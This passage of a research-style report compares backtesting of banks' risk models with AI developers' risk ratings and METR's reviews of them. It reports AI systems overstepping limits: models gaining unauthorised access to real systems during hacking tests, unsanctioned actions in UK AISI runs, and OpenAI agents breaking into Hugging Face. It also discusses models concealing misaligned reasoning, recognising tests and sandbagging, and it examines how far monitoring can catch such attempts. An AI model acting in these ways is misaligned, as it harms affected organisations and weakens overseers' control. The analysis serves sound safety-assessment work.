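| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 3.53 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 3.77 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 3.88 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 3.99 (for 10) |

The committee meant the increases to bring a bank back to the 1% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%. Under a normal distribution, the loss that a bank exceeds on 1% of days is 1.13 times the loss it exceeds on 2% of days, and 3 × 1.13 = 3.40. The last column extends this calculation to the other rows. The committee wrote that concern about unusually frequent extreme losses also influenced the increases, but the increases are almost identical to those calculated from a normal distribution, so they include hardly any allowance for such losses.

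In the yellow zone, the multiplier rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic, and the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the model.

### How often the test is wrong

Even with 250 observations a year, the test is often wrong. The next table shows how models of different quality would score if daily results were independent. The second column assumes a normal distribution.

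| Days on which losses really exceed the stated figure | Stated loss too low by | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 0% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 12% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 19% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 25% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |

An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone in any one year, and about a 68% chance of doing so at least once in ten separate years. A model with twice the intended rate of exceptions has a 43.9% chance of not receiving a higher multiplier. Requiring more exceptions before raising the multiplier would penalize fewer accurate models but miss more inaccurate ones. The committee therefore created the yellow zone, where supervisors can consider other evidence.

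The way a bank calculates its profit can also hide exceptions. If a bank states a possible loss of $100 million, loses $105 million on its positions and earns $10 million in fees, its net loss of $95 million doesn't count as an exception. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models on profits that included fees and trading within the day, and that this could lead supervisors to accept a bad model.

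### Where the 3 came from

The increases from 3 to 4 correct for each bank's own errors. The base of 3 is a protective margin that applies even to banks with a perfect record. The committee justified it by listing weaknesses that such models share. Extreme price movements are more common than the models predict, past prices may be a poor guide to future ones, and a model based on end-of-day positions misses trading during the day. These are good reasons for a margin, but they do not explain why it should be 3 instead of 2 or 5.

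In 1997 Gerhard Stahl, a German bank supervisor, offered a mathematical argument for a multiplier of 3. Chebyshev's inequality states that, whatever the shape of a distribution, at most 1/k² of outcomes lie k or more standard deviations from the mean. If the distribution is symmetric, half of those outcomes are losses, so losses that large make up at most 1/(2k²) of all outcomes. Setting 1/(2k²) equal to 1% gives k = 7.07. A bank that assumes a normal distribution would put its 1% loss at 2.33 standard deviations, and 7.07 is about 3 times that.

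Multiplying by 3 therefore protects against almost any error about the shape of a symmetric distribution, if the bank's standard deviation is right. If the true standard deviation is three times the bank's figure, the multiplier is only just enough for a normal distribution and leaves no margin for extreme losses.

### The gain from reporting too little

The multiplier does little to deter deliberate understatement. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is 100 and it reports 50. Under a normal distribution, its losses would exceed 50 on about 31 days a year, far into the red zone. But its multiplier would rise only to 4, giving a requirement of 4 × 50 = 200, compared with 3 × 100 = 300 for an honest bank. A smaller understatement also lowers the requirement until exceptions accumulate, after which the higher multiplier roughly cancels the gain. Closer scrutiny and the possible loss of permission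 to use its model are stronger deterrents.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks understate their risk more when capital is scarce. They collected 497 quarterly observations of value at risk and exceptions from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Exceptions are a good measure of understatement because a bank that takes more risk should also state a larger possible loss, so its exceptions should rise only if the stated loss is too low.

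The researchers compared each bank with its own average and allowed for shocks that affected every bank in the same quarter. When a bank's equity (shareholders' capital as a share of assets) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The effect was stronger for banks with larger trading operations and when the financial system was under stress. Stated losses also responded less to recent market volatility when equity was low, which suggests that banks used their freedom to choose the volatility figures in their models.

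Another explanation is that banks short of capital had also bought assets that their models handled badly. Begley and colleagues address this by comparing banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. Banks just above the boundary had already had the largest single increase in the multiplier, so they had less to lose from further exceptions. They had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. This only partly supports the case for underreporting, because several recent exceptions also suggest a bad model. But bad models alone would not easily explain the whole pattern. Sizova, who collected a larger sample by hand, also found evidence of underreporting.

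### Two estimates for the same borrower

German loan data separate self-interest from lack of skill more convincingly. In 2007 Germany introduced the Basel II rules, which let banks use their own estimates of default probability to set the capital for loans. Banks moved their loans to this system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, two banks could therefore lend to the same firm and both estimate its default probability, although the estimate affected only one bank's capital requirement.

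*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this difference to study the 45 German banks that adopted the new system. For the same firm in the same year, estimates of default probability were 22% to 29% lower when capital requirements depended on them. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Researchers can detect bias with this comparison without waiting for the firm to default.

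The lower estimates were also less accurate. From 2008 to 2012, banks put the average default probability of loans under the new system at 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% defaulted each year. For loans still under the old system, the average estimate was 2.6% and the default rate was between 1.9% and 2.6%. Banks charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, so they probably had some idea of the true risk.

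Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for loans under the new system by €34.7 billion, or 76%. This rough figure implies a correction factor of about 1.8. Basel II multiplied the modelled requirement for loans by only 1.06, which regulators had chosen to keep total capital in the banking system about the same.

Supervisors had approved every model in advance and banks had to validate them annually, yet the bias appeared in all five years. Banks do not seem to have simply lowered their old estimates, because the figures for existing borrowers barely changed when a portfolio moved. In 2009, estimates were too low by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The use of the estimates had changed how people made them, as with cost estimators who expect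 an uplift, so a correction factor calculated from the older loans would have been too small.

### Overstated losses before 2008

Banks' estimates of trading losses had the opposite error before the financial crisis. An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter, but the banks that Begley and colleagues studied averaged only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006. Under a normal distribution, this means they overstated their daily losses by about 28%. Some may have done so to avoid attention from supervisors. Others may have used price data from more turbulent years, or had fees that offset their losses.

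A supervisor who calculated a correction factor from this record at the end of 2006 would have got about 0.8 and reduced banks' capital just before the crisis. From 2007 to 2009, the average rose to 1.52 exceptions a quarter, or about six a year. Six exceptions raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.5, which adds only 17% to capital, and the increase comes after the losses, when new capital is hardest to find.

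*Banks Next Top Model* attributes large losses at many banks during the crisis to failures in managing market risk. Counting exceptions gave little warning of how large the losses would be, because a loss 1% above the stated figure counts the same as one ten times as large. The test also covers only single days, but some assets fell in price for months while banks could not sell them. In 2008 the banks in Begley and colleagues' sample had to hold an average of $1.7 billion in capital for market risk, and none had to hold more than $4.7 billion. JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion in a single trading scandal in 2012.

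More daily data from the calm years would not have solved the problem. Two hundred and fifty quiet days test a model 250 times in quiet markets, but they provide almost no evidence of how it will perform in a crisis. In a crisis, the exceptions arrive together and largely share one cause, so they are closer to a single observation. The multiplier of 3 may have prevented even worse losses, but no one could tell from the daily record whether 3 was enough.

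### Basel III and the output floor

After the crisis, the committee changed the figure that supervisors multiply. In 2009 it added a requirement based on a period of severe market stress. The final Basel III rules for market risk replace value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, which reflects how large the extreme losses are. The rules again use a stressed period, and they assume that some assets take much longer than ten days to sell.

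The multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2.0 rather than 3 to 4. It applies to a larger starting figure, calculated from a crisis, so the lower multiplier does not by itself mean less capital. Supervisors still count daily exceptions, and ten of them still raise the requirement by a third. Banks must now exclude fees from the results they test, and a trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year loses permission to use its model.

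The output floor limits how far a bank's models, taken together, can lower its capital requirement. Regulators express capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one of the same size. The bank calculates this total once with its models and once with standard weights set by regulators. It must then use the modelled total or 72.5% of the standard total, whichever is higher. If the standard total is €100 billion and the modelled total is €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

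Such a floor would probably have done little to correct the German underestimates. The average risk weight was 49% for loans under the new system and 62% under the old one, a ratio of about 80%. The two groups of loans had similar collateral, so the modelled figure was probably above 72.5% of the standard one even though the capital requirement was far too low. The floor works better against extreme understatement. But a bank with unusually safe loans may have to hold as much capital as one with riskier loans in the same category, which weakens the incentive to lend safely.

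### Adoption by late 2026

According to the Basel Committee (2026), the output floor was in force in about 85% of its member jurisdictions at the end of September 2026, but the new market-risk rules were in force in just over 40%.

The European Union began applying Basel III in January 2025 and is raising the output floor in stages. It has postponed the market-risk rules to January 2027, partly to avoid disadvantaging its banks against foreign competitors (JD Supra, *Prudential regulation in 2026*). It may also weaken the floor. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) compares several options and finds that making the temporary exemptions permanent would reduce requirements the most by 2033. Britain plans to start applying Basel III in January 2027. Canada adopted the floor early but stopped raising it in 2025, leaving it at 67.5%.

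In March 2026, American regulators proposed that banks with at least $700 billion in assets use a single set of capital rules instead of the current approaches based on internal models (Orrick, 2026). The plan would end the use of models for credit and operational risk, and it rejects the output floor for market risk (Mondaq, *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*). The Federal Reserve (2026) expects the proposals to reduce large banks' capital requirements modestly, so standard rules need not be stricter than models. Its board is due to vote on the final version on 10 December 2026, according to Gayed (2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

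## AI developers' risk assessments and what was found later

AI developers assess the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, so their estimates can't be checked against losses the way supervisors can check a bank's every trading day. Developers usually describe the risk in words such as "very low" or "low". Some of these ratings have since changed and outsiders have reviewed others, so there is now a short record of claims and later findings. Most of it concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

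### What developers publish

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) was the company's first sabotage risk report. It assessed the risk that the model Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, for example by tampering with safety research, and rated that risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

Anthropic now plans to publish a report every three to six months. In the February 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated four dangers:

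| Danger | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotage the organisations that use them | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research, and progress becomes fast enough to upset the balance of power or escape human control | Very low |
| AI helps individuals or small groups obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| AI helps better-resourced groups create new kinds | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

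None of these ratings includes a probability. Anthropic does quantify the potential harm. It treats sabotage as a priority because it could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more, but gives no figure for how likely such an increase is.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind often state instead whether a model has reached a capability threshold. According to FutureSearch, the model card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon lists the thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as "not reached". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. Capability thresholds concern what a model can do, not how likely it is to do it or whether safeguards would stop it, so Anthropic's ratings are closer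 to risk estimates.

### Who writes and reviews the reports

These reports are self-assessments. Anthropic staff wrote the 2025 pilot report, and another team at the company reviewed it. METR, an outside nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, then reviewed it too.

METR saw Anthropic's unredacted report, read internal documents and questioned employees. An early draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The final version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Measuring developers' errors from published reports therefore misses mistakes that reviewers caught and developers fixed before publication, just as a cost overrun looks smaller when measured from a later budget.

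METR's access has varied since then. For its October 2026 review of the misalignment section of the August report, METR saw only Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could veto publication. For METR's November review of the section on automated research, Anthropic provided extensive internal data but kept the right to redact. The August report includes a review written by Claude. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but did not.

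METR also makes its own assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk from AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which participated in the study.

### Misalignment risk without a probability

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* contains the most detailed argument. It covers models up to 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. In the report, "misalignment" roughly means that something in a model's processing could influence its output in ways a well-informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

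Anthropic defines the risk as the catastrophic harm expected from misalignment with safeguards in place. It excludes misalignment that someone engineered on purpose and considers only eight pathways to harm, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. It argues that this list is sufficient and that the risk from engineered misalignment is low.

The remaining risk has three parts. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, meaning that it affects a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. As Mowshowitz explains, Anthropic expresses each part as a product:

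risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This resembles a probabilistic risk assessment, except that the inputs are words.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or harm | Will safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
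| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Readers can interpret these words very differently and still fairly say that they agree with Anthropic. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000 and expects safeguards to prevent 70% of the harm. Another takes it to mean 1 in 20 and expects safeguards to prevent 60%. For pervasive misalignment, the first would expect 0.03% of the possible harm and the second 2%, almost 70 times as much.

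The parts also depend on each other. Much of the argument relies on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz makes a related objection to the middle row of the table. If severe, pervasive misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, then detection has already failed, so the safeguards are less likely to work in that case.

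He also rejects the claim that the eight pathways are sufficient, because Anthropic designed its defences with those pathways in mind and a real accident may follow a different one. Reactor and rocket analysts have the same problem when their lists leave out scenarios.

By Anthropic's own reasoning, its claims implied a "very low" risk, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. This is a kind of safety margin, though its size is unknown.

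### The record so far

The table lists claims from 2026 for which there is a later finding. All but the last two rows begin with a rating from February.

| Claim | Later finding |
|---|---|
| February: sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and other models is "very low but not negligible" | August: the rating for newer models is "low", and a search uncovers a break-in from January by an early version of Opus 4.6 |
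| February: risk from known chemical and biological weapons is "very low but not negligible" | August: some traffic had lacked blocking classifiers for about eleven months |
| February: risk from automated research is "very low" | August: the rating is "low", with less confidence |
| 7 April: testers had tried to defeat the system that monitors Claude Mythos Preview | 10 April: they had tested one key component, not the full system |
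| August: AI has not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research | November: METR thinks "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" |

The April correction comes from the changelog of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The third row is open to dispute because ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the automated research rating as unchanged at "low", while the February table gives "very low".

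### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

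Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. In August, it found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates this incident to January and attributes it to an early version of Opus 4.6, the main model in the February report. The evidence therefore existed when Anthropic wrote "very low", but nobody had found it.

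The fourth incident is also relevant to how far monitoring can be relied on. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to attempt harm many times and that someone would notice at least one attempt. If monitors have an independent 1% chance of catching each attempt, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one in 300. But if all 300 attempts are unmonitored, the chance is zero. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice, because it found the first three incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted a review. However, these were transcripts of tests, while Anthropic's argument mainly concerns its staff's everyday use of the models.

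The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). Anthropic's first search had found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The models, tests and definitions of an incident all differed, so neither rate reliably predicts the other or how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

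The company's explanation of the incidents changed as well. It wrote to Congress that they were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back, according to a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier publications, so knowing about the January incident might not have changed the February rating.

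The two ratings also cover slightly different things, because Anthropic's February definition of sabotage included inadvertent harm, while the August definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The biological classifiers are programs that scan conversations with Claude and block those that could help someone make a weapon. In the February report, Anthropic listed them first among the protections for its more capable models. In August it disclosed that traffic from contractors had run without the blocking classifiers for about eleven months. According to ai.rud.is, the company had not noticed the gap earlier and changed its rating for known weapons retroactively.

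In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safeguard that it had assumed was working everywhere. The gap must have begun by about September 2025, at least five months before the February report. This is the clearest mistake in the record because the changed rating can be explained without a new model.

The size of the mistake is much less clear. A missing safeguard does not mean anyone misused the model, and contractors are presumably easier to identify than anonymous customers. The true risk may have been only slightly higher than Anthropic believed.

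### How much AI was speeding up research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is roughly double the pace of progress before AI began to accelerate it. In the August report, the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning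 threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2.03 is tiny, but it matters because they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A reader of the public report would have learned that the company was below the threshold, but not how close it was.

METR also estimated the acceleration independently. Most of the staff who worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The range is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.) METR attributes most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. The estimate is for October, three months after the period the August report covers, so it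 cannot show by itself that the August figure was wrong. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the estimate is difficult for others to check.

### OpenAI's agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the break-in surprised officials. In August, OpenAI announced that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the break-in and similar problems across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

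The surprise of people at OpenAI at the break-in suggests that they had underestimated the danger, but this counts as an error in a risk estimate only if they had made one. OpenAI's capability thresholds are not predictions of how often agents will leave a test environment, so the break-in neither confirms nor contradicts them.

An earlier assessment of an OpenAI model does not fill the gap, because it concerned an older model and a different kind of failure. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the evaluation results were not misleading.

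The incident is more useful as a test of Anthropic's list of pathways. Mowshowitz argues that most of the damage at OpenAI, including corruption of the training process, was incidental, and that a threat model focused on intentional harm would miss much of it. If he is right, the incident is an example of an underappreciated risk in NASA's sense.

### Where outside reviewers agreed

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in every review described here.

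| Date and subject | Agreed with the rating? | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Yes | The model might reason about misaligned goals without revealing it |
| March 2026, sabotage | Yes | A model that recognises a test may behave better during it |
| February 2026 report, automated research | Yes | The evidence does not establish the conclusion |
| October 2026, misalignment | Yes, as a best guess | Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk |
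| November 2026, automated research | Yes | The models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

This is evidence against a large bias, since METR saw private material and was willing to criticise. But METR's reviewers read Anthropic's answer and arguments before giving their own, unlike the German banks that lent to the same firm and each made their own estimate. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. They agreed with the company mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave little credit to the safeguards or alignment training.

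METR's agreement sometimes depended on what happened after a model's release. In its review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is sensible to consider outcomes in this way, but the January break-in had already happened and nobody had found it. The break-in took place in a test of an early version, so it does not contradict what METR said about public use, though it does show that a lack of reported incidents can be partly due to a lack of searching.

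METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating in the February section on automated research if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had reported the model automating a field of research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one, which presumably made the results look slightly more reassuring.

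METR's criticisms have in some ways been more informative than its agreement. It objected that the February argument overlooked that a large speed-up could come before full automation, and METR reported such a speed-up in November. In March it noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed and suspected that more remained undetected. The January incident came to light five months later. However, METR raised many objections, so a few were likely to match later events by chance.

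After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude's review of them found the same four incidents but nothing else as severe. This makes a large number of undiscovered break-ins less likely, though the result depends on the accuracy of both the scan and the review.

Developers also sometimes err on the side of caution. According to a news report reposted by Webull, Anthropic is acting as though its models have crossed a threshold for weapons risk. OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that Astra had a particular ability.

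### The direction of the errors

Going by the February table, Anthropic had raised three ratings by August and apparently lowered none. If increases and decreases were equally likely, all three changes would be increases one time in eight, which is weak evidence of bias even if the changes were independent. All three ratings also started at or near the bottom of the scale. A "very low" rating has little room to fall, so later changes would tend to be upward even if the original ratings were unbiased.

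The models had also changed since the February ratings, which were mainly for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, which followed in April, was the first model able to find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically, and Mythos 5 and Model 2 came after it. "Very low" may have been right for Opus 4.6 and "low" for its successors. To measure the error in the first rating, Anthropic would have to reassess Opus 4.6 with what it knows now, as NASA's analysts did for the first Shuttle flight.

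Some errors are also more likely to be discovered than others. A break-in leaves victims and logs that can show a developer rated a risk too low, but rating a risk too high leaves no comparable evidence. Anthropic publishes long reports and admits mistakes in them, so critics have more material to examine than they do for a company that publishes less. The number of known errors per developer may therefore depend more on how much each developer discloses than on how accurate its assessments are.

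No catastrophe has tested any of the ratings, but a year without one was likely whether the risk was 1% or 10%.

Errors in claims about safeguards and evidence are more revealing, because a more capable model cannot explain them. Anthropic wrongly believed that its classifiers covered certain traffic, that its first search had found all the incidents, and that testers had attacked a whole monitoring system rather than part of it. Each error made the situation look safer than it was. The public version of the August report was also more reassuring than the private one about the speed of research. Jurkovic and colleagues similarly had the impression that examples withheld from the public made monitoring look weaker. In 2025, by contrast, METR had found Anthropic's redactions reasonable.

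These cases suggest that developers overestimate how well their safeguards and checks work. The cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often this happens, and they do not show how much it changes the risk of a catastrophe.

Anthropic's commercial reasons to report low risks may explain some of the error, but outsiders with no product to release underestimated the acceleration too. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one, according to Mowshowitz. At least part of the error therefore probably came from the difficulty of judging a technology that is changing so quickly.

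## How a correction for AI risk estimates could be calculated

The known errors in AI developers' assessments mostly made their systems look safer than they were. Nobody appears to have proposed a number to correct for this. The closest proposal concerns critical systems in general, such as aircraft and reactors. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) proposes that companies and regulators study how often and how badly past safety claims were wrong, and allow for similar errors in new claims.

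A regulator could calculate a correction for AI risk estimates in at least three ways: by using NASA's ratios, by comparing developers' smaller claims with outcomes, or by adding the risk that a developer's safety argument is wrong. Developers already use some margins, but these apply to tests of what a model can do.

### Margins in AI safety frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels and committed the company to pausing training if a model was about to outgrow its safeguards. It measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without better methods. Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in it, and aimed for tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level.

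Suppose the danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, so the tests give a warning at 100. A model at 99 passes, and its next test comes at 396, only about two-thirds of the dangerous level. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue safely during the tests, but it did not use a record of past errors to set the buffer's size. If it had misjudged the dangerous level by a factor of 2 and the danger began at 300, the model could have passed that point before the next test.

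The buffer also lasts for less time when progress is faster. In a later illustration, Anthropic supposes that effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the same buffer lasts about five months.

The 2023 policy also had margins that were less visible. A model passed a test task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeded 7% of the time had about an even chance of passing. Anthropic reasoned that such a model would probably be easy to improve. Anthropic also counted any dangerous ability that a model could gain from further training costing less than 1% of the original training.

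METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks as of that December. Anthropic still called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. It used calendar time because it had no measure of how much those improvements added. OpenAI treated any single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and Google DeepMind tried to test models with the kinds of tools later products would probably include. In the passages METR quotes, neither company says how much its tests might underestimate a model's abilities.

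The main provisions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, contain neither the fourfold interval nor the sixfold buffer. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it relies on written arguments about risk instead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That is reasonable, but outsiders no longer have a number they can check.

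Few other AI companies use safety margins, partly because few have defined the risk limit that a margin would protect. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against practices from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median framework scored 18%, and every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. They recommend building safety margins into thresholds because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

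IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* comes closer to a safety margin for probabilities. It tentatively suggests that companies set the risk threshold for one safety level a hundred times lower than the threshold for the next. If the higher threshold were 1 in 10,000 a year, the lower would be 1 in a million. If a model's risk reached the higher threshold but the developer underestimated it fiftyfold, the developer would still apply at least the lower level's safeguards. The gap makes such errors less harmful but does not correct the estimate.

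Converting a sixfold margin on effective compute into a factor on probability requires knowing how fast risk grows with ability. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make the general point that abilities are a source of risk and that ability test scores are only an input to a risk estimate.

### Borrowing NASA's ratios

To use NASA's table of correction factors, a regulator has to judge a developer's technology, time pressure, priorities and management. The technology is easy to judge, because the table's conditions include scaling a design beyond what engineers understand, and AI developers do this routinely. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers fit models to data instead of assembling them from parts people designed, so developers have no complete account of how a model works.

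Time pressure is at least significant. Anthropic justifies its 2026 policy partly by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Priorities and management are harder to judge from outside. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. But at least 200 employees see its final, unredacted version, and staff can report violations anonymously. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented a role resembling a dedicated executive risk officer, and that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

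| View of the developer | Correction factor | A stated risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety comes before cost and schedule, and management is inclusive | About 3 | About 1 in 3,300 |
| Cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety, and management is fairly hierarchical | About 5 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Extreme time pressure, and safety comes well behind | Up to 10 | Up to 1 in 1,000 |

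A correction factor of five is the most defensible starting point, because Benjamin and colleagues consider it typical of complex systems with little or no operating experience. Using the table requires a full probabilistic risk assessment and comparison with similar systems that have long operating records, but Anthropic's risk reports describe likelihoods in words, and no similar system has a long record.

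The factors also come from rockets and reactors that failed often enough for researchers to count the accidents. That evidence doesn't show that risk estimates of 1 in a million are wrong by the same factor.

Experience may help AI developers less than it helped rocket engineers, who could fix each fault that a failure revealed and keep flying much the same design. AI developers replace a model within months, and its successor can fail in new ways. Unlike a rocket, an AI system may also recognise when it is being tested. Stelling and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems might conceal dangerous abilities. If they do, assessments could miss more of the risk as models improve.

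A regulator could still test whether the borrowed factor applies to AI by using failures that happen often enough to count. A developer would estimate the probability of each way its agents might leave a test environment, add up the probabilities, and compare the total with how often the agents left. If the outcome ratio were near 5 for several kinds of failure, the borrowed factor would have some support. The UK AI Security Institute's exercise, in which a model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, cannot be used for this test because Anthropic's risk ratings included no probability to compare with that rate.

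### Backtesting smaller claims

Benjamin and colleagues suspected that the pressures behind cost overruns also lead engineers to miss safety risks. Their examples include the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes, whose inflation-adjusted costs grew to more than three times the original estimates. If they are right, observed cost overruns may indicate the size of unobservable errors in risk estimates.

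AI developers make many claims that outcomes could confirm or refute within months. A developer may believe that outside testers will not find a general way around a safeguard within 90 days, that a filter covers all traffic from a group of customers, or that the next model will stay below a threshold. In 2023 Anthropic promised to forecast each model's abilities before training it, including the likelihood of reaching the next safety level. If it saved those forecasts, some of the data for backtesting may already exist.

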